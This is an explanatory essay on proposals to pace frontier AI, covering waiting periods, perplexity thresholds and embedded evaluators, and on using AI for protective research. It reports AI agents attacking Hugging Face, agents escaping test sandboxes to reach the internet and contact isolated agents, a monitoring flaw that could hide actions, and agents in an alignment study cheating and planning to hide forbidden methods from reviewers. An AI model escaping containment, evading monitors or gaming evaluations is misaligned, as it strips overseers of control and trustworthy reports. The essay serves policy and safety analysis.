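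Amodei said he changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. The attack did little damage, but he feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned group of agents might be able to hijack computers across the entire internet. He gave no calculation to support this.

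His September essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with ongoing access similar to an employee's. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law might otherwise forbid cooperation. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it.

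Embedded evaluators would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished models, check whether it follows its own safety rules, and report incidents. There is a precedent in banking, where some supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks neither company has given outsiders fully employee-like access, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

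Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, sets out five principles for a law:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models and audit the developers.
- Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.
- Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its more capable successor with no human involvement.
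- The authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

He still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states might build the technology first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

### What OpenAI and its rivals' employees want

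Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also distinguishes pacing from stopping. In September he said the company now prepares a *safety case*, a reasoned argument that the work will be safe, before any reinforcement learning expected to make a model much more capable. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that he accepted slower progress and did not want to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law.

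OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, proposes two principles. The first is to limit how far superintelligence exceeds people, because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if nobody could understand it. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is to require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the models are doing.

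OpenAI says its September pause had "a real competitive cost" and that it does not know whether other companies follow comparable standards. Its statement sets no penalty, and OpenAI does not say in it who would verify compliance or where the first threshold should be. Under Amodei's plan, the law would settle all three.

Before Amodei's first essay, 1,178 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had made a more modest request in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, they asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow frontier AI if that became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate pause, so somebody who opposes slowing down today could sign such a letter. Preparing early makes sense because some methods for verifying a slowdown could take years to develop.

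### How a waiting period limits self-improvement

Amodei's proposed speed limit is a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to develop its successor. A qualified agency could extend the wait. He compares the limit to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control.

How much a waiting period slows a company depends on how much of the research AI is doing. If a new model would make research 20% faster, a company that waits 60 days to use it loses about 10 days, because with the model it could have done the same work in 50. Anthropic would lose a little over two days from its 14-day wait.

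A waiting period has a much larger effect if AI can build its successors by itself. If each model needs ten days to produce the next, there could be 36 new generations in a year without a wait. With a 60-day wait, each generation would take 70 days, so there could be only five, and people would have time to examine each one. The rule restricts companies little now and would restrict them most if AI began building its own successors, which makes it easier to adopt in advance than a general pause.

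A company could get around the waiting period by releasing a series of small improvements, none of which counts as a much more capable model, or by using the previous model for research while it waits. The exemption for safety work in Anthropic's voluntary version is also hard to define, since teaching a model to follow instructions reliably makes it more useful as well as safer. Embedded evaluators could help by checking which models the researchers used and for what.

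### Choosing a threshold

A capability threshold needs a measurement that companies can share. OpenAI prefers *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that prediction is the main source of a model's intelligence.

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. OpenAI calculates log-perplexity by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results over text not used in training. A lower score means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means that the geometric mean of those probabilities is about 37% (e^−0.99).

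| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| OpenAI's recent models | Below 0.8 | Above 45% |

Differences this small can matter. OpenAI's models gained powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics as the score fell below 0.8. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to pass it until they have a better way to monitor models. Researchers now rely heavily on reading the reasoning that a model writes down, which may stop working if models do more of their thinking without writing it out.

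Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists several weaknesses in the measure that Pachocki admits. Companies test on different texts, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Training a model to reason step by step can make it far more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a developer could stay within the limit and still build a dangerous model. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and as models approach it, ever smaller changes in perplexity may represent ever larger gains in capability.

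*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who was unsure that perplexity is the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Pachocki and OpenAI both propose using perplexity alongside other measurements. A threshold could combine perplexity with tests for specific dangers, such as the ability to break into a network.

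In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) thought that careful research on AI risk could easily take decades to mature. He preferred that companies commit to rough thresholds early, without waiting for better measurements, and keep revising them, much as they release and improve their products. This gets a rule in place sooner, but a company that can revise its own threshold can also weaken it when it becomes expensive, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause.

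### Four ways to slow down

A compute cap limits how much computing power a developer may use for training or research. Neither Amodei's principles nor OpenAI's statement includes one, but it would be the easiest of the four limits for outsiders to check.

| Method | What it slows | What it lets through | How outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in training | New, more capable models | Use of existing models, new methods, production of chips | Inspect large data centres, embed evaluators |
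| Waiting period | AI helping to build its successor | Human research, help from older models | Read records of which models researchers used |
| Compute cap | The largest training runs | Better methods, smaller specialised models | Count chips and monitor their work |
| Capability threshold | Models at the limit without safeguards | Anything below the limit, abilities that tests miss | Run independent tests |

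A fixed compute cap weakens over time because better methods let developers get more capability from the same compute. A capability threshold avoids this problem, but inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can measure a model's capabilities.

A pause is simple to describe but hard to sustain, because it stops useful work along with dangerous work. A threshold places no burden on developers until they reach it, and then the full burden applies at once. Waiting periods spread the burden over time but don't limit how capable models may eventually become. Governments could combine these measures, for example by using chip counts to identify the companies that need testing and a waiting period to give the testers time.

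These methods don't determine how fast progress should be. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz writes that the computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks people can stay in control of AI only if they cap the rate of progress, but that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or implement the cap.

### Can outsiders confirm a delay?

Outsiders had not seen Anthropic's original November start date, and they cannot watch training begin. Tech Trenches also points out that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The delay did not frighten investors. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day it announced the postponement, 11 days after it joined the stock market, though index funds also had to buy them.

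There is some evidence that the delay is real. In the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month to guard against theft. A false statement there could have serious legal consequences, so the delay probably wasn't invented. Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures might slow it relative to its competitors and reduce its revenue. But outsiders can't tell from the prospectus how much faster the company would otherwise have moved, because it may have kept its researchers and chips busy with other work.

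Embedded evaluators could settle most of this if companies told them the planned dates in advance and let them publish their findings. A company would then have to explain a missed date to evaluators who had seen the original plan. Evaluators are in a weaker position if the company can dismiss them, which is one reason to require companies to give them access.

### Whom would the rules favour?

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged Anthropic's leaders sincere, but a sincere company can still support rules that benefit it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that large developers can afford the lawyers such rules require and would use the rules to keep newcomers out. He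 also asks who would control the officials with the power to stop a model.

His second point is stronger. In June the Commerce Department showed how quickly an official could force a company to withdraw its main product, and the order did not set out the evidence. Amodei's earlier legislative proposal included protections against political favouritism, and any power to block models would need them.

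The charge of regulatory capture fits some proposals better than others. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the plan for federal rules OpenAI published in June gave far more detail on overriding state laws than on the thresholds, measurements or assessors the system would depend on. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company seeking only to protect itself probably wouldn't ask for either.

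A capability threshold can also put the leading developer at a disadvantage, because it reaches the threshold first and has to stop while followers continue until they catch up. Newcomers are at a disadvantage later if they must pay for the same safeguards and tests with much less revenue. Governments could exempt small developers, as the draft by Obernolte and Trahan would, and could also pay for some of the testing.

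Altman sees the same difficulty. Inc. Russia reports that he wanted a way to slow down that would neither let the largest developers shut out competitors nor look like collusion. An agreement that legislators wrote after public debate would raise less suspicion than one the companies made among themselves.

### China and stockpiled chips

If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, China may catch up. Amodei replies that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and can protect that lead by tightening its controls on chips. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests, because a Chinese company that can follow the frontier may not be able to push it much further. If he is right, Chinese developers depend heavily on copying, and an American slowdown would slow them too.

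The evidence for this is incomplete. DeepSeek followed OpenAI's o1 in four months, which shows that a Chinese company can quickly match a published result, but not how long it would have taken to get there first. Using up the whole lead to find out would be unwise, but American companies could slow down for a few months, watch whether Chinese progress also slows, and then decide whether to continue the slowdown. If the lead is six to twelve months, a six-week delay uses up between about an eighth and a quarter of it.

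A longer pause could also end in a sudden jump in capability. Suppose the compute available to a developer doubles each year, and better methods make that compute three times as effective each year. Effective compute then grows sixfold a year, so the first model trained after a two-year pause could use 36 times as much as the last model trained before it.

This is a good argument against a long pause that restricts only training, but a weak one against delays of a few weeks, since at the same rate six weeks would produce a jump of only about 23%. Governments could limit the problem of a longer pause by also restricting the production or installation of chips, and by requiring developers to resume in small steps with a safety review at each one. Researchers might also discover fewer new methods during a pause if they couldn't test them on large models.

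### Are a few weeks enough?

Other critics think the companies are doing far too little. In November the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* also quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act.

Six weeks is too short to offset the recent acceleration. Even if Anthropic made no progress for six weeks of a year and spent the other 46 advancing at 1.9 times its earlier pace, the rate METR measured, it would still advance about 1.7 times as fast as it used to over the whole year.

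Delaying the dangerous capability by six weeks would also reduce the risk only slightly. In the earlier example, where protection arrives 24 months late, the cumulative risk would fall from about 21% to about 20%, and only if no rival developed the capability sooner.

Amodei answers that a six-week delay is substantial for a company whose rivals are only a few months behind. The size of these leads supports his claim, because six weeks is half of a three-month lead. But with leads this short, no single company can gain the year or two he wants by delaying on its own. His voluntary delay is useful mainly if it helps persuade others to slow down or gives legislators a working example.

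Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every important developer took part. Amodei might still refuse, since he also argues that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely. His critics doubt the claim about safety, and Mowshowitz complains that Amodei gives no evidence for it. If that claim is wrong, pacing would give people more time but still end with a system they couldn't control.

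### What the companies did with the time

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own systems that let them move between machines, communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from, and reach the internet.

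OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and warned the makers of the affected software. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. A programmer had fixed the underlying mistake in February without knowing it was dangerous, but nobody had released a new version, so users remained exposed. Brotli's maintainers have now released one, which also helps users outside OpenAI.

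These repairs probably made escape harder. OpenAI also reported that its agents had found no easy way to reach the internet without its monitors noticing. But OpenAI had strengthened the same research environments in August, and a model still got out in September. On 22 October, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research disclosed further weaknesses that they had found in a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw affecting the safeguards it was using, though METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

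A fairer test would run the same agents against the old and the new defences and compare how often they escaped. Even a large improvement would show only that the models were better contained, not that they had become less inclined to escape. Reducing that inclination is the harder problem, and the one for which Amodei most wants time. Anthropic's delay is supposed to include work on it, but the delay could end as early as January.

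Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra had a more direct effect, because it kept the public from using a model that had exceeded its authority in tests. But OpenAI still has the model, and this year's break-ins began inside AI companies, with models that were still being trained or tested.

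## Using AI to speed up the protective side

OpenAI used AI agents to find holes in its own defences. AI might also help other kinds of protection arrive sooner. Amodei writes that well-directed AI systems are "likely to be among our best tools" against AI that other people build carelessly or misuse.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI that can replace human researchers to bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The new technologies would include weapons, but also defences and better ways of monitoring agreements. But people would not think or learn any faster, and many institutions would keep their old timetables. If events had moved ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that having to decide within 24 hours would have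 led to a much riskier course.

According to *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, people can influence which uses of AI come early. They can collect training data for a protective tool, build tests of how well it works, and persuade whoever controls the computing power to give it priority. Even a small speed-up might mean the tool arrives before the danger it addresses. One company or donor can usually speed up a tool alone, whereas delaying a dangerous technology often requires agreement among rivals.

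### What computation can and cannot speed up

AI helps most with thinking, writing and analysing data, but each part of protection also includes steps that AI speeds up less.

| Part of protection | What AI could speed up | What it could not speed up much |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive research | Reading, designing experiments, simulation | Trials on people and physical equipment |
| Software repair | Finding flaws, writing and testing fixes | Getting every organisation to install them |
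| Law | Drafting, translating, sorting public comments | Elections, consultation periods, court cases |
| Verification | Analysing satellite images and chip records | Making and fitting devices, training inspectors |
| Agreements | Searching for terms both sides might accept | Learning whether a rival keeps its word |

Suppose a protective programme takes 36 months, of which 24 are research and 12 are installation. If AI makes the research k times as fast, the programme takes 24/k + 12 months. A tenfold speed-up cuts the total to 14.4 months. A hundredfold speed-up saves only about two months more, and faster research can never bring the total below 12 months because installation still takes that long.

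The dangerous side may have no such minimum, because an attacker may need only one working copy. Suppose a dangerous capability also takes 24 months of research but needs no installation, and both projects start today.

| Research that AI makes ten times as fast | Capability arrives | Protection arrives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 24 months | 36 months | 12 months of exposure |
| Both | 2.4 months | 14.4 months | 12 months of exposure |
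| Dangerous only | 2.4 months | 36 months | 33.6 months of exposure |
| Protective only | 24 months | 14.4 months | Protection comes 9.6 months early |

If AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, the exposure window stays the same length but opens after about ten weeks instead of two years. If AI speeds up only the protective research, doubling the speed is enough to close the window. So the argument for AI-assisted protection depends on favouring protective uses or shortening the installation.

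People can shorten the installation by building spare factories, training inspectors and settling who will pay before the research is finished. If they could do half of the 12 months' work in advance, the window in the second row would shrink to six months.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give similar advice. They see little point in spending more on searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far better. But they would start early on treaties and on training people, which can take years however capable AI becomes. This reverses the common habit of waiting for an invention before preparing to use it.

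### Writing a fix and getting it installed

AI can already repair software quickly under test conditions. DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of a contest for automated repair systems in August 2025. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real programs and repaired 43 of them, taking about 45 minutes on average.

Outside a contest, most of the delay comes after someone finds the flaw. The security company Tuskira studied about nine weeks of reports from Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that defenders received early. According to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026), the reports yielded about 25 confirmed flaws a day, and maintainers visibly repaired about 1.5 a day. Maintainers typically acknowledged a report within about five hours, so they were not ignoring the reports.

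Tuskira estimates that three to five months pass between a private report and an installed repair at a large company. Testing takes two to six weeks of that for ordinary software, because a fix can break something else. A stricter check on incoming data, for instance, may reject data that the software used to accept. AI could run many of these tests, but a hospital would still have to decide when it can safely restart its machines.

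AI has also given software maintainers more security reports to deal with. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to receive about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now receives about 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. In July the American government launched a programme called Gold Eagle to set up a clearing house for such reports, which could at least remove the duplicates.

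Anthropic has the same trouble with its own findings. By 8 October it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and manually reviewed about 6,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) quotes the company describing itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

Anthropic has made more progress with its own systems. It has dealt with more than 18,000 flaws there, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). That is many times the number of published open-source repairs from its scanning project, though the two counts may be based on different definitions of a flaw.

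### AI agents that do alignment research

Alignment research looks easier to speed up than software security, because much of it is done on computers and a company can apply the results to its own models. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic asked whether models that help build their successors could also help align them. In the accompanying experiment, reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open problem of training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it, and the agents outperformed human researchers. People will face a version of this problem if they have to supervise AI more capable than themselves.

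In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) reported a broader test. Agents worked on ten alignment failures, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief.

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate evaluator then measured how much the method had closed the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score. For example, a method that raised a model's score from 60% to 90% closed three-quarters of the gap.

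Chen and colleagues took precautions against misleading scores. They combined three to five benchmarks so that a method scored zero overall if any one of them showed no improvement. They also hid another benchmark from the agents, and used a monitoring model to reject methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on the secret benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The gains did not carry over when the agents had optimised for a single benchmark, so the agents still needed people to supply a good range of tests.

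### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, and on average the agents took 6.4 hours to overtake it. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150.

Chen and colleagues caution against treating this as a direct comparison. The people had to submit an idea without testing and improving it, while the agents could try repeatedly. The agents' score was also the best of about 150. If 150 equally good methods each had a small random error in their scores, the highest would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. The results on the secret benchmark are better evidence that the improvements were real, because the agents could not optimise for it.

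One of Anthropic's charts makes the agents' lead over human researchers look larger than it was. It shows the agents closing 85% of the gap on deception and people closing 20%, but the 20% is an average over six researchers. Elsewhere in the summary, Anthropic says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human method.

The winning methods may have made the models worse at following instructions. All ten lowered the models' scores for this, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was small enough to be chance, but a drop in all ten is less likely to be. The check for lost ability could reliably reject only methods that lowered scores by more than about 11 to 13 points. A company might refuse to adopt a method that made its product noticeably worse.

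In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This setup is closer to what companies would want from automated research, since a weaker model was improving a stronger one. But the agent optimised for the same kind of automated audit that produced the score, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model behaves outside the audit.

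### Can people trust the results?

Chen and colleagues chose failures that benchmarks can measure. Other safety work depends more on judgement, such as deciding whether a company's argument that its model is safe is sound. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI agents could make many errors in such work without anyone noticing. If developers train agents to satisfy human reviewers, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents built from the same model may also miss the same errors, so adding more of them as reviewers might help little, just as extra inspections help little when a violator can evade them all in the same way.

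A false assurance of safety could be worse than no assessment, because it might lead a company to release a dangerous model.

Even in this study, Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of the 39, the agents reran the same method hoping for a luckier score, but some agents planned to hide forbidden methods from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. However, the monitor could read the agents' reasoning, and the agents weren't trying hard to escape detection. A more capable and more determined agent might cheat without being detected.

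One reply is to use AI first where people can easily check the answer. A programmer can test a repair without trusting the model that wrote it, and an evaluator can run a secret benchmark. This would still leave the hardest alignment problems to slower methods. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes every experiment long. They worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability.

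That would make the exposure window longer. If AI made dangerous research in the earlier example ten times as fast but protective research only three times as fast, the capability would arrive after 2.4 months and protection after 20. The window would grow from 12 months to 17.6.

### Negotiators and inspectors

AI could also help people reach agreements. Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine in experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain and published the results in 2024. Members of small groups wrote down their opinions on a political question, and the AI drafted a statement that the whole group might accept. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56% of the time, but the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. The people in the groups also didn't have the reasons to bluff that governments have.

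MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest dealing with bluffing by having each side tell an AI delegate the worst terms it would accept. The delegates would then negotiate, report only the agreed terms and forget everything else. Forethought makes a similar proposal for arms inspection, in which an AI inspector would examine secret material but could not leak it.

A trustworthy AI inspector could make it worthwhile to read all of a state's code and models, which exposed too many secrets in the earlier bargaining example. If the inspector cut the monthly loss from exposure from 1.8 to 0.5, the inspection would need to find cheating within 5.3 months to deter it, and it takes only two.

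Both governments would have to believe that the inspector had no hidden loyalty to its maker and that nobody could extract the information it had examined. It would also have to run on computers that both trusted. Forethought adds that tools for making binding commitments could encourage extortion by making threats credible.

### Governments that adopt AI slowly

In 2025 the British government tried an AI tool called Consult on more than 2,000 public responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. The tool identified nearly the same themes as officials did. An agency reading thousands of comments on a proposed rule could save weeks this way, but the public would still need time to write the comments.

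Governments must let officials use such tools. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, British and American rules made it hard for civil servants doing sensitive work to use the most powerful models available to the public. They recommend changing those rules, arranging secure access and training staff before a crisis. Even then, leaders may ignore good advice. They already choose advisers partly for loyalty and shared ideology, and may choose AI systems the same way.

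Some delays come from required waiting periods. American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine for COVID-19 almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly in part because they had to give at least 15 days' notice. Faster analysis would not have shortened the notice period. Officials could decide in advance which waiting periods to suspend in an emergency and which protect the public well enough to keep.

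### A share of the computing power

Companies will build profitable protective tools without much encouragement. Forethought thinks outsiders could speed these up by only weeks or months, but could speed up less profitable ones by many months or even years. For example, banks will pay for AI that stops fraud, so a donor's money probably achieves more if it funds AI for verifying a treaty that hasn't been signed, which hardly anyone else will pay for.

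Inside an AI company, protective research also competes for computing power. Suppose a company gives 5% of its research computing to safety and 95% to making its models more capable. If it raises safety's share to 20%, safety researchers have four times as much computing power as before, while capability researchers lose about a sixth of theirs. Safety research would not move four times as fast, since some experiments take time regardless of computing power and researchers may already be pursuing their best ideas. But the change would both speed up safety research and slow capability research a little.

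Companies can break such promises quietly. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to align superintelligence. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned the following May and said it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team. (Leike later joined Anthropic and is one of Wen's co-authors on the weak-to-strong study.)

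Embedded evaluators could check whether a company kept a promise like this if they had first agreed with the company on what counts as safety work. Anthropic's waiting period already exempts such work, and Tech Trenches complains that the company itself decides what qualifies. During its current delay, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others, UA.News reports. But if AI agents take over more of the research, the number of engineers will be a weaker sign of a company's priorities, and evaluators will need to know how much computing power the safety teams receive.
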